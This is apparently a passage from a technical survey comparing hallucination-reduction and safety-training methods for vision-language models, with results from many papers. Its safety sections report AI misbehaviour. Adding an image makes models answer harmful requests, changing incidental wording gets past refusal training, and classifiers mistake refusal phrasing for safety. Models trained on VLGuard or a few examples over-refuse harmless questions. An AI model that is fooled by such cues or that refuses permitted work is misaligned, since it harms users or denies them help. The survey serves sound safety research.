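That difference also makes the comparison slightly favor the trained models. More than half of all object mentions repeat an object already named in the caption, and each correct repeat lowers the hallucination rate per mention. Repeats don't affect the share of captions that name any absent object. At equal coverage on the first COCO set, this share was 14.8% for RLAIF-V and 22.4% for the early-stopped base model. It was 14.0% for CHAIR-DPO and 18.6% with early stopping. CSR had no advantage (21.0% against 20.0% with early stopping), and HA-DPO did worse than early stopping.

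An untrained model can also do better than early stopping. Asking LLaVA-1.5 to describe the image "briefly" lowered hallucinated mentions from 14.4% to 11.5% and coverage only from 80.5% to 79.0%. That is more than a quarter of RLAIF-V's reduction in hallucinated mentions, with an eighth of its loss in coverage.

### Why longer captions don't restore the lost objects

The control shows what a model can gain from losing coverage, but it doesn't show that the trained models lose objects by stopping too soon. Lee tested that separately by lowering the end token's score in the trained models to make them write more. With fewer than 5% of captions hitting the length limit, RLAIF-V recovered 2% of its lost coverage, CSR 4% and CHAIR-DPO 9%. CHAIR-DPO's captions grew from 78 to 117 words. In these three models, 94% to 96% of the added mentions repeated objects already in the caption. For example,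 RLAIF-V ended one caption with a sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake, though it had already mentioned the people and the cake.

In its captions of the same photographs, the base model, LLaVA-1.5, named 47% to 48% of the objects that these three models missed. Training had made the three models less likely to name these objects anywhere in the caption, even though the base model could describe them.

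Another of Lee's tests shows how this happens in RLAIF-V. Lee measured how much training had changed the log-probability of each object word in the base model's captions. On average, it fell by 6.9 nats for absent objects and 2.7 nats for real ones. Training therefore suppressed absent objects much more strongly, but it also made real objects about 15 times less probable in these captions. Some of the fall for both may reflect a change of style, since the captions were in the base model's words.

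Lee then repeated the measurement with an unrelated photograph in place of the right one. RLAIF-V's gap between real and absent objects shrank from 4.2 nats to 0.9, so most of it depended on the image. The gap would have stayed the same if the model had learned only which words tend to be wrong, which makes this good evidence that RLAIF-V learned to make more use of the image. For CHAIR-DPO, the gap was 0.5 nats with either photograph, and for CSR and HA-DPO it was slightly larger with the wrong one. What those three models learned about these captions could have come from the text.

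### Yes-or-no questions

Training made RLAIF-V worse on POPE. Its accuracy in the easiest setting fell from 88.4% to 82.8%, and its yes ratio fell from 40.6% to 33.5%. These figures imply that after training the model recognised 66% of the objects that were present, down from 79%, and wrongly reported 0.7% of the absent ones as present, down from 2.2%.

Lee applied the same kind of control here, adding a constant to the base model's preference for "yes" over "no" until its yes ratio matched that of each trained model. The adjusted base model's accuracy was within 0.8 points of the trained model's in every setting for all four models, and the two gave the same answer to at least 94% of the questions. On POPE, preference training therefore changed how readily the models said yes but hardly affected their ability to tell present objects from absent ones. For RLAIF-V, this contrasts with the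 evidence from captions, possibly because POPE asks about one object at a time, without a long description that might mislead the model.

### Putting objects back

Since the base model still names many of the lost objects, Lee tried adding them to the trained model's caption. For each object mentioned only in the base model's caption, the method checks the probability the base model assigned to the word when generating it. If the probability is above a threshold, the method appends a sentence of the form "There is also a handbag in the image." It needs no training and doesn't check the object against the photograph, but it requires running both models.

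Lee set the thresholds on the first set of photographs to bring coverage back to the base model's level, then tested them on the second. For RLAIF-V, a probability threshold of about 28% raised coverage from 66.4% to 79.2%, against 80.1% for the base model. But the share of distinct named objects that were not in the photographs also rose, from 8.4% to 21.6%, most of the way back to the base model's 26.9%. CHAIR-DPO and CSR ended within 2 points of the base model. More than half of the objects the method added were not in the photographs. In the truck example, it restored the truck but also the nonexistent car and fire hydrant.

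A stricter threshold is more useful. When Lee aimed for half of the lost coverage, RLAIF-V reached 72.3% coverage, and 12.1% of the distinct objects it named were not in the image. At the same coverage, the early-stopped base model's figure was 17.5%. CHAIR-DPO had a similar advantage, but CSR's was too small to be certain.

All of Lee's results come from one old base model, one prompt and greedy decoding. They cover only objects, mostly from COCO's 80 categories, and not colours, counts or relations. They also show how much published gains can depend on the test. POVID's developers had reported that it halved the share of captions that mention an absent object, but in Lee's setup this share rose from 47.2% to 58.0%. POVID left out too few objects to be included in Lee's main comparison.

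### Both families against the same control

Fazli and colleagues used the same base model, prompt and number of COCO photographs as Lee, and their unmodified LLaVA-1.5 had nearly the same scores (14.8% hallucinated mentions and 79.6% coverage). Training-free methods can therefore be roughly compared with Lee's early-stopped model. The table also includes the CRoPS results of Anand and colleagues, who used sampling. The last column gives the early-stopped model's rates on each of Lee's two sets of photographs. These rates differ by up to about 2 points between the sets.

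| Method | Weights changed | Hallucinated mentions | Coverage | Base model stopped early at similar coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | yes | 3.4% | 68.4% | 7.7–9.0% |
| CEI | no | 9.5% | 68.6% | 7.7–9.0% |
| HA-DPO | yes | 12.1% | 76.2% | 10.6–12.8% |
| AFTER | no | 10.5% | 76.5% | 10.6–12.8% |
| CRoPS | no | 10.2% | 76.3% | 10.6–12.8% |

None of the three training-free methods clearly beats cutting LLaVA-1.5's captions short. RLAIF-V does, by a wide margin, but HA-DPO doesn't, so changing the weights doesn't guarantee a better tradeoff between hallucination and coverage. The comparison slightly disadvantages CRoPS because it was run with sampling, which causes extra errors.

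PTI could be a partial exception among training-free methods. Zhang and colleagues tested its components separately on LLaVA-1.5. Changing only the last text token lowered the share of captions that mention an object not in the image from 47.4% to 40.8% and raised the F1 score from 75.3 to 76.5. Changing only the image positions lowered the share to 16.8%, but F1 fell to 70.3. The image-position change therefore produces nearly all of PTI's reported reduction but also lowers coverage.

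### ADAPT: a direct comparison

Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, report results for both families on the same base models, together with a method of their own that combines them. ADAPT has three parts:

1. The model writes its first five tokens, and ADAPT turns the model's attention over the image into a map of the relevant regions. It then highlights those regions, masks some of the rest, and gives the model the altered image.
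2. While the model writes, ADAPT compares its attention with this map and nudges it back when it drifts.
3. DPO trains the model to prefer a good answer given the highlighted image over a bad answer given a noisy one.

The first two parts need no training. The table gives the share of AMBER descriptions that contain a hallucination. OPERA is a form of beam search that penalises relying too heavily on a few earlier tokens.

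| Method | Weights changed | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 36.4% | 44.4% | 21.9% |
| VCD | no | 34.7% | 40.8% | 23.9% |
| OPERA | no | 30.3% | – | – |
| DPO | yes | 34.5% | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| mDPO | yes | 24.5% | – | – |
| ADAPT, first two parts | no | 16.7% | 23.7% | 19.5% |
| ADAPT, all parts | yes | 15.2% | 13.5% | 13.1% |

Plain DPO clearly beats VCD on both Qwen models, but neither improves LLaVA-1.5 much. The LLaVA figures for DPO and mDPO are identical to those in Wang and colleagues' 2024 mDPO paper, so they probably come from models trained on that paper's data. ADAPT used training pairs from RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, so its lead over those two is hard to attribute to its method.

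ADAPT's training-free part looks competitive with preference training, but Yao and colleagues don't report coverage, which is needed to judge this result. Highlighting the regions that the model attends to in its first five tokens may well hide small objects elsewhere, which would keep the model from describing them. Highlighting alone lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 36.4% to 18.7%, a larger drop than either of the other parts produced. The team also chose the attention-map settings by their hallucination score on AMBER, the benchmark in the table.

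Preference training slightly reduced general ability. On MME, LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 1,511 before training, 1,443 after plain DPO and 1,460 after ADAPT's version of DPO.

### Data, computing power and running time

Training takes a lot of computation once, while most training-free methods add some to every answer. Anand and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both timed these methods on LLaVA-1.5 7B. The first team reports the total time for a captioning run on one A100 processor, and the second reports the average time per answer.

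| Decoding | Total time | Relative to plain | Time per answer | Relative to plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 215 s | 1.0 | 2.7 s | 1.0 |
| SID | 510 s | 2.4 | – | – |
| Beam search | 531 s | 2.5 | – | – |
| VCD | 550 s | 2.6 | 5.5 s | 2.0 |
| CRoPS | 652 s | 3.0 | – | – |
| OPERA | 1,947 s | 9.1 | 19.5 s | 7.2 |
| ADAPT | – | – | 3.8 s | 1.4 |

VCD runs the model a second time for every token, which at least doubles the running time. OPERA also needed 40% more memory. A preference-trained model takes as long as its base model to produce an answer of the same length.

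RLAIF-V's data collection and training took 432 processor-hours. VCD added about 2.8 seconds to each answer in Yao and colleagues' test, so its extra running time would exceed that total after roughly 560,000 answers. RLHF-V trained in under 8 processor-hours, which VCD's extra time would exceed after about 10,000 answers, though RLHF-V's developers also had to pay for human corrections. These are rough figures from different hardware, but a busy service would pass either number of answers quickly. For someone running an open model on a few thousand images, a training-free method uses less processor time.

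Some training-free methods avoid ongoing extra computation during generation. PTI intervenes only once per answer, and early stopping saves time. At RLAIF-V's level of coverage, Lee's early-stopped base model wrote 52 words per caption instead of 90.

### Combining the two

Lee found that adding VCD to the preference-trained RLAIF-V model raised hallucinated mentions from 3.4% to 5.1% and lowered coverage from 68.4% to 68.1%. On the base model, VCD raised hallucinated mentions from 14.4% to 15.0% without changing coverage. Lee describes this as an exploratory check, but it fits the earlier evidence that VCD's subtraction doesn't specifically target hallucinations.

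ADAPT gets a better result from combining the two families, at least on newer models. Adding preference training to its two training-free parts lowered the AMBER rate by only 1.5 points on LLaVA-1.5 7B, but by 6 points on Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 10 points on the 3B model. The extra training made almost no difference to any of the three models on MMHal-Bench, which has few questions that need long descriptions. Without coverage figures, one can't tell whether the two parts correct different errors or each make the model mention a little less.

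Combining training-free methods can also raise accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' test, adding PTI to PAI, an attention method, raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the hardest POPE setting from 76.9% to 78.8%. Adding PTI to VISTA raised it by 0.8 points. Zhang and colleagues don't report the yes ratio for these combinations, so a shift towards answering yes or no could account for gains of this size.

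### Recent base models

Trained and training-free methods both have less to correct in newer models. On Qwen2-VL, the training-free method CRoPS lowered the rate of hallucinated mentions from 8.0% to 6.9%, while coverage fell from 68.1% to 67.4%. On LLaVA-NeXT, the rate fell from 8.9% to 8.1% and coverage stayed the same. Naming fewer objects can't explain much of these gains, but they are small and measured against sampling. OPPO, a trained method, also made only a small gain on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though it didn't reduce coverage.

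Trained models show larger gains on questions about fine details. In *FINER*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that mix one false detail with true ones, such as asking whether a picture shows a cat and a pillar when it shows a cat and a door frame. Each question is paired with one whose details are all true. Both have five possible answers, and a model scores only if it gets both right, so guessing would succeed 4% of the time and a model that rejects everything would score zero. The pairing controls for caution much as matching coverage does for captions.

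They then trained four models with ordinary DPO on similar questions about other images. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter text model, wrote the preference pairs from existing captions. Training used 40,000 to 160,000 pairs and ran on two to four H100 GPUs.

| Model | Pairs correct, questions with several relations | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Average on six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 7.6% → 24.2% | 43% → 40% | 48.4 → 50.3 |
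| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30.1% → 38.3% | 18% → 15% | 69.8 → 70.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 49.8% → 64.1% | 19% → 14% | 68.1 → 68.7 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 47.0% → 71.2% | 11% → 10% | 68.0 → 69.4 |

The gains on these questions are much too large to be noise, and general ability didn't decline. But the training questions closely resemble the test questions, and the changes on MMHal-Bench amount to one to five answers. POPE accuracy rose by less than a point for every model.

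Xiao and colleagues found that preference training with DPO raised InternVL3.5-8B's score on questions with several objects from 74.2% to 76.5%, while supervised fine-tuning on only the correct answers from the same data lowered it to 37.5%.

A newer base model helped more than most of the older alignment methods. On questions with several objects, LLaVA-RLHF, RLHF-V and OPA-DPO, all with 13 billion parameters, got 11% to 13% of pairs right, while RLAIF-V 12B got 62%. Without FINER's training, Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 69% and InternVL3.5-8B scored 75%. The newer models are therefore better at rejecting false details in a question, but these scores don't measure how many objects they would name in a description.

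## SPA-VL and Safe RLHF-V: preference training against harmful answers

Training a model to hallucinate less does not teach it to refuse harmful requests. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen et al., 2025) applied RLHF-V's method to Qwen2-VL-7B, and GPT-4o rated the result less safe than the original model on all five safety tests. The trained model won 32% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% means no difference. Developers therefore collect separate training data for safety.

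### Why refusals weaken when an image is added

Most vision-language models start from a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) used text-only questions to measure how much of this refusal behavior the vision-language model keeps. Vicuna 7B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, answered 9.5% of the harmful questions in a test called XSTest, while LLaVA-1.5 answered 26.5%. XSTest also includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Vicuna answered 74.0% of these and LLaVA-1.5 answered 91.2%.

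Visual instruction tuning had made the model more willing to answer all questions. Its ability to tell harmful from harmless questions hardly changed, according to the noisy-judgement analysis used earlier for POPE. The instruction data was partly responsible, since an automatic classifier flagged 247 of LLaVA's examples as harmful. Retraining without them lowered the rate on harmful questions, but only to 22.5%.

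Adding an image does much more damage. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) used 1,110 harmful requests from the VLSafe dataset, each paired with a harmless photograph that the model doesn't need in order to answer. The table gives the unsafe response rate.

| Model | Text only | Text and a caption | Blank image | Photograph |
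|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1.9% | 5.5% | 56.9% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.7% | 1.3% | 38.5% | 31.8% |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.1% | 5.3% | 52.4% | 57.1% |

A blank image had about the same effect as a photograph, so the picture's content can't explain most of the loss. The gap was smaller on another set of 330 prompts, where LLaVA-1.5 7B gave unsafe answers to 12.7% without an image and 21.5% with one.

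Liu and colleagues looked for the cause of unsafe answers in the model's internal state after it has read the whole input. Inputs with an image formed a cluster well apart from text-only inputs, the kind used to train the language model to refuse. When the researchers moved the internal states back towards the text-only cluster, the 7B model's unsafe response rate on VLSafe fell from 61.5% to 3.2%. This is much better evidence that the shift causes the unsafe answers than the separate clusters alone.

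These three models attach a separately trained vision encoder to a finished language model. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu et al., 2026) calls this late fusion and describes a move towards models that integrate images and text more deeply. The shift might be smaller in models that process both in one shared space from the start, but results from LLaVA can't show whether it is.

Sometimes the harm lies only in the combination of image and text. In *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a user asking how to take the items in a picture across a border. The question is harmful if the picture shows drugs and harmless if it shows a suitcase, but the model refused both times. Li and colleagues then took ten harmful requests that the model had handled correctly and replaced the images with harmless ones. The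 model wrongly refused half of them. Ten examples are only an illustration, but they show that a correct refusal doesn't prove the model used the image.

### VLGuard: supervised fine-tuning on refusals

Zong and colleagues built the VLGuard dataset to restore the lost refusals. Its 2,000 training images, 977 of them harmful, come from existing collections of hateful memes, misleading advertisements and private photographs. GPT-4V wrote one request for each harmful image, and a harmful and a harmless request for each harmless image. It also wrote the target answers. Because each harmless image appears with both kinds of request, a model can't learn to refuse from the image alone.

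The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B on these roughly 3,000 examples, either alone or with 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's training data. Even the larger run took under an hour on two A100 GPUs. The first three columns of results show the share of harmful inputs that the model answered, and the last shows over-refusal on XSTest.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful request, harmless image | Harmful image | Harmful text questions | Harmless text questions refused |
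|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 72.6% | 26.5% | 8.8% |
| VLGuard only | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 58.4% |
| VLGuard and ordinary examples | 0.9% | 0.2% | 6.0% | 19.2% |

Training on VLGuard alone made the model refuse more than half of the harmless questions. The model's average score on general vision-language tests barely changed (61.4 before and 61.6 after), so those tests would not have revealed the problem. Adding ordinary examples to the training data removed most of the over-refusal, but the rate was still twice what it was before VLGuard training.

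Part of the improvement came from the model getting better at telling harmful questions from harmless ones. It answered 6.0% of the harmful questions and refused 19.2% of the harmless ones. If it had only become more reluctant to answer, the same noisy-judgement calculation predicts that it would have refused about a third of the harmless questions to reach that 6.0%.

That test contains only text. For harmless requests about harmless images, Zong and colleagues had GPT-4V compare the model's answers with reference answers GPT-4V had also written. The model won 18.8% of the time before training and 19.0% after, so it probably wasn't refusing many ordinary questions about pictures. This is a weaker check than XSTest because nothing suggests the requests were designed to sound dangerous.

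Safety training on text did not carry over to images. After fine-tuning on a text-only safety dataset, LLaVA refused every harmful instruction in AdvBench, a text benchmark, but still answered 85.1% of VLGuard's harmful requests about harmless images. This would be expected if images push the model away from the states in which it learned to refuse.

### SPA-VL: a hundred thousand preference pairs

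Supervised fine-tuning shows the model one acceptable answer to each request. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPA-VL*, instead built a dataset of 100,788 preference pairs, of which 93,258 are for training. It covers 15 categories of harm, including fraud, defamation, privacy and risky financial practices, divided into 53 subcategories. An automatic pipeline produced the pairs:

1. It searched LAION-5B, a large collection of web images, with six different keywords for each subcategory.
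2. Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision wrote a simple question about each image, and Gemini 1.0 Pro turned it into a harder question and a harder statement.
3. Twelve vision-language models supplied answers. The pipeline picked two for each question, from models with different safety ratings.
4. GPT-4V chose the better answer for harmlessness and helpfulness together. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, to reduce position bias.

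People agreed with GPT-4V's labels on 94% to 98% of the pairs checked. But the labels only rank the two answers, so the preferred one can still be unsafe. MD-Judge, a safety classifier, rated 42.2% of the rejected answers and 11.7% of the preferred ones as unsafe. If these ratings are right, training makes some harmful answers more probable relative to the worse answers they were paired with.

Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on these pairs with DPO and, separately, with PPO. They measured the unsafe response rate on HarmEval, which has 265 questions, five for each subcategory. They measured helpfulness on HelpEval, which also has 265 questions and uses GPT-4 to compare the model's answers with GPT-4V's. Before training, the model's unsafe response rate was 44.2%.

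| Training pairs | DPO, unsafe | DPO, HelpEval wins | PPO, unsafe | PPO, HelpEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43.4% | 24.1% | 43.4% | 19.0% |
| 1,000 | 26.0% | 35.7% | 41.9% | 28.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 40.9% | 0.0% | 67.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.0% | 45.7% | 0.0% | 52.1% |
| 90,000 | 0.8% | 50.6% | 0.0% | 71.0% |

Unsafe answers almost disappeared by 10,000 training pairs. With only 265 test questions, a model that gave no unsafe answers could still have a true unsafe rate of about 1%, so the table isn't enough to rank the larger runs on safety.

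The helpfulness scores warrant more caution. The 7B LLaVA is probably not a better assistant than GPT-4V, even though it beats GPT-4V on 71% of questions. GPT-4 judged these answers partly on safety, so a safer answer could win without being more useful. Preferred answers in the training data were also about a fifth longer than rejected ones, and an automatic judge may favour longer answers. The PPO score also falls by 15 points as the training data grows from 10,000 to 30,000 pairs, then recovers.

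One published example shows what the judge may be rewarding. Asked for a degrading, ageist way to mark someone's 28th birthday, the original LLaVA suggested an insulting card. The DPO model declined briefly. The PPO model called such language inappropriate and then listed kind ways to celebrate. The PPO model's answer is better than a bare refusal, but the example doesn't test how the model handles harmless requests that look suspicious, and the main safety results don't include an over-refusal rate.

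Zhang and colleagues trained models on about 10,000 pairs each, using answers from only the safest models, only the least safe models, or all twelve. Under a known text-based attack, the model trained on answers from all twelve answered 7% of harmful instructions, compared with 65% for the one trained on the safest models' answers and 61% for the one trained on the least safe models' answers. The researchers argue that a model needs to see both good and bad behaviour to learn the difference. Mixing the three types of question also led to fewer unsafe answers on HarmEval than using any one type.

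Safety baselines vary so much between papers that only comparisons within one study are very informative. Zhang and colleagues report that LLaVA complied with 98% of AdvBench's plain instructions before preference training, while Zong and colleagues measured 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5 7B on the same benchmark. The prompts, settings or scoring must have differed, and a gap that large could hide most differences between training methods.

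### Does SPA-VL teach a model to use the image?

Li and colleagues criticise SPA-VL because its questions often seem to make sense without the pictures, and because GPT-4V rather than people ranked the answers. Ji and colleagues tested the first complaint by giving two models the text alone and then the text with its image. For one of the models, Qwen2-VL-7B, adding the image raised the unsafe response rate from 4.0% to 10.8% on SPA-VL, and from 3.6% to 27.6% on BeaverTails-V, Ji and colleagues' own dataset.

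The result for LLaVA-1.5 is much less clear. Its rate rose by 18.8 points on SPA-VL and 21.6 points on BeaverTails-V. This kind of test also can't separate the effect of an image's content from the effect of including an image at all, since a blank image was enough to make LLaVA unsafe in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Swapping each image for an unrelated one would show more directly whether the content matters.

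Li and colleagues turned human preferences about text into preferences about images. They started from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had ranked answers to harmful requests. For each request, a program found a named entity, looked up a picture of it, and had a language model rewrite the text so that it no longer named the entity. For instance, a question about a particular person becomes a question about the person in the picture. Filtering cut 44,849 examples to 5,667. The resulting dataset, MMSafe-PO, keeps the human rankings, although people made them for the original text.

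They also changed the loss. Their method, blind preference optimization (BPO), has the model answer each request without the image and uses that answer, $y_b$, as a further rejected answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(h(y^{+})-h(y^{-})\big) - \log\sigma\big(h(y^{+})-h(y_b)\big)$$

Here $h$ is DPO's scaled log-ratio, always computed with the image present. The first term is ordinary DPO, and the second discourages responses the model would generate from the text alone, somewhat like POVID, which discourages words that come from the language prior.

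| LLaVA-1.5 | MMSafe-PO, unsafe | HarmEval, unsafe | MM-SafetyBench, text only | MM-SafetyBench, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 44.2% | 77.1% | 63.0% |
| DPO | 17.8% | 28.3% | 75.6% | 56.0% |
| BPO | 10.9% | 7.6% | 58.0% | 56.5% |

The last column averages three versions of MM-SafetyBench that include images. BPO did clearly better than DPO on text-only requests but no better on requests with images. This is strange because BPO is meant to make the model pay attention to images, and it suggests that BPO mostly made the model more cautious about the wording of requests.

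When Li and colleagues removed the human-ranked pairs and kept only the blind answers, the unsafe response rate on MMSafe-PO stayed at 38.9%, so the blind answers help only alongside ordinary preference pairs. The safety scores also don't measure whether the trained model would now answer the suitcase question, the failure that motivated the method.

### Safe RLHF-V: separate scores for helpfulness and safety

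A single preference label can't show that one answer is more helpful while the other is safer. For example, detailed instructions for something dangerous are more helpful than a flat refusal but less safe. Ji and colleagues gave each pair of answers in BeaverTails-V two labels, one for the more helpful answer and one for the safer answer. The dataset has about 32,000 prompts in 20 categories of harm, and its unsafe answers are graded as minor, moderate or severe.

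They then trained two models on these labels. The reward model $R$ learns helpfulness with the same pairwise loss as in LLaVA-RLHF. The cost model $C$ learns harmfulness, and its loss has an extra part:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(x,y^{h})-C(x,y^{s})\big) - k\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(x,y^{h})\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_s\,C(x,y^{s})\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $y^{h}$ is the more harmful answer and $y^{s}$ the safer one. The signs $s_h$ and $s_s$ are $+1$ if the answer is unsafe and $-1$ if it is safe, and $k$ sets the weight of the second part. The first part only ranks the two answers. The second part pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below, so a score's sign indicates whether the answer is safe. Two unsafe answers might score 3 and 1, and two safe ones −1 and −3, a distinction that SPA-VL's labels can't make.

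Safety was harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model picked the more helpful answer 82.2% of the time, while the cost model ranked the answers correctly only 54.5% of the time, close to chance. With 30,000 pairs, these figures rose to 86.3% and 80.4%. With the larger set, the cost model also gave 89.7% of answers the correct sign.

Training looks for the most helpful model whose cost stays at or below zero:

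$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y)\le 0$$

Ji and colleagues handle the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight on harm that changes during training:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big], \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\lambda+\alpha\,(J_C-b),\;0,\;\nu_{\max}\big)$$

$J_R$ and $J_C$ are the average reward and cost of the model's current answers, $b$ is the permitted cost, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $\lambda$ rises when answers are too harmful, which gives harm more weight in training, and falls when they are safe enough, which gives helpfulness more weight. Safe RLHF-V adds the ceiling $\nu_{\max}$ for vision-language models because training could collapse without it.

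PPO then updates the model using a combined advantage, $(\hat A_R-\lambda\hat A_C)/(1+\lambda)$. Take an answer that is more helpful than expected ($\hat A_R = 2$) but also more harmful ($\hat A_C = 1.8$), and let $\alpha = 0.1$ and $b = 0$:

| Situation | $\lambda$ | Combined advantage | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | (2 − 1.80) / 2.0 = +0.10 | more probable |
| After a batch with average cost +3 | 1.3 | (2 − 2.34) / 2.3 = −0.15 | less probable |
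| After a batch with average cost −2 | 1.1 | (2 − 1.98) / 2.1 = +0.01 | almost unchanged |

Training can thus encourage or discourage the same answer, depending on how safe the model's recent answers have been. In the published training run, $\lambda$ rose quickly to its maximum, stayed there while unsafe answers became rarer, oscillated, and then fell to zero. When Ji and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ instead, the results depended heavily on the value they chose, and extreme values produced gibberish. With the adaptive rule, Qwen2-VL won about 70% of comparisons on both helpfulness and safety for every starting value they tried.

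However, the stated objective requires the constraint to hold for every answer, while the method adjusts $\lambda$ based only on the average cost. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 average zero, so they would satisfy the constraint on average even though the tenth could be seriously dangerous.

### Results on both axes

GPT-4o compared each trained model with its base model. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, first for safety and then for helpfulness. A share of 50% means no change.

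| Test | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2-VL 7B | LLaVA-1.6 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-V | 58% / 77% | 69% / 72% | 58% / 63% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 72% / 77% | 78% / 58% | 71% / 70% |
| SPA-VL | 62% / 61% | 68% / 63% | 68% / 68% |
| VLGuard | 85% / 79% | 78% / 87% | 83% / 72% |
| VLSBench | 61% / 81% | 61% / 85% | 53% / 62% |

Safe RLHF-V improved both safety and helpfulness for all three models on all five tests. The paper's headline improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness appear to be relative to the 50% baseline, so they correspond to win rates of about 67%, not to a one-third drop in unsafe answers.

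Training for safety alone made models safer than Safe RLHF-V did. On BeaverTails-V, LLaVA-1.5 won 96% of safety comparisons after PPO on the safety labels and 79% after DPO on them, compared with 58% for Safe RLHF-V. DPO on the helpfulness labels lowered the model's safety win rate to 24%. On VLGuard, PPO on the safety labels gave a helpfulness win rate of 59%, compared with 79% for Safe RLHF-V. Safe RLHF-V therefore gives up some safety for helpfulness. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful the remaining unsafe answers are, which win rates don't measure.

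"Helpful" also means something unusual when most of the test requests are harmful. BeaverTails-V gives refusals with warnings and explanations a higher safety grade than refusals without them, and a judge is likely to find them more helpful too. Much of the gain in helpfulness could therefore come from better refusals. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but a different one from answering harmless requests that look suspicious.

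Like Safe RLHF-V, OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5, assesses the safety of answers instead of sorting requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. Its reward penalises severe violations more heavily and otherwise favours helpfulness, so the model can give general information and leave out the dangerous details. Safe RLHF-V, by contrast, adjusts the weight on harm according to the model's average behaviour.

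For requests with images, the OpenAI system cards discussed in the opening section report only safety. Safe RLHF-V reports both safety and helpfulness for such requests, but only relative to a weak base model. Neither source reports the share of harmless image requests that the model refuses, which would be the most useful number here.

### Refusals that depend on superficial cues

A near-zero unsafe response rate can be misleading even when the judge is accurate. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that some incidental words in VLGuard's training requests almost determined the target answer. "Share" appeared only in harmful requests, and more than 80% of the harmless ones began with the same question word. A model can reduce its training loss by learning these associations, without judging whether the request is harmful.

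A version of LLaVA-1.5 7B whose training included VLGuard answered almost none of VLGuard's harmful requests in their original form. When the researchers changed an incidental cue in the wording but kept the harmful meaning, the model answered 29% after one attempt, over 50% after three, and close to 90% after many. Paraphrases that kept the cue had little effect. This is good evidence that the model relied on the cue and not just on exact phrases from its training data.

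The same shortcut causes over-refusal. The model often refused harmless questions that began with a word typical of VLGuard's harmful requests. So missed harms and needless refusals can have the same cause, and making the model more or less cautious overall will not fix both.

This finding also weakens an earlier argument for VLGuard. Zong and colleagues removed all privacy examples from a 500-image training set and found that the model still refused every harmful privacy image in the test. They took this to mean that the model had generalised to a new kind of harm. But GPT-4V wrote the privacy requests with the same instructions as the other requests, so a model that had learned only the typical wording might also have refused them.

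Chen and colleagues address this bias with machine unlearning, which makes harmful answers less likely without training the model to produce a refusal. One of their two methods, negative preference optimization, resembles DPO with only the rejected answer. They report up to 60.27% fewer successful attacks and over 84.20% fewer needless refusals. Training without stock refusals keeps the model from learning to link them to superficial words in a request. But the harmful requests still share wording, so the model could learn to suppress answers to requests with that wording. Writing harmful and harmless requests in matching words would remove the source of the bias.

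Later work has mostly built on this criticism. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) accepts that supervised safety training reinforces such correlations, and calls over-refusal a persistent problem for both training-based and training-free methods. It instead trains models on threat-related images without explicit safety labels, so the data contains no refusals for particular words to predict. *Safety Mirage* arguably shows a flaw in particular datasets rather than in safety fine-tuning itself. Training on VLGuard made LLaVA better at telling safe from unsafe requests on XSTest, whose questions did not come from VLGuard, so the model had learned more than VLGuard's wording.

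Safety judges can also learn shortcuts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that classifiers tend to treat refusal wording as a sign that an answer is harmless, even when the answer also contains harmful content. In two of the training datasets it examined, refusals of harmful prompts were almost always labeled harmless. The shortcut also appears in LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard, two widely known classifiers. Safety training that teaches stock refusals could therefore raise a model's measured safety more than its actual safety. Zong and colleagues' main measure has a similar weakness because it relies on standard refusal phrases, but they also checked their results with a classifier and human judges.

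### Safety training for reasoning models

Models that reason before they answer also over-refuse, and very little training data can cause this. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fine-tuned three reasoning models on ten safety examples. They became nearly as safe as models trained on 1,000 examples, and in some cases safer. The study concludes that the models already had the relevant knowledge and that training only activated refusals. But all ten examples were harmful requests with the same response template, so the models linked the template to refusing and refused many harmless requests too. LLaVA's over-refusal after training on VLGuard alone looks like the same effect.

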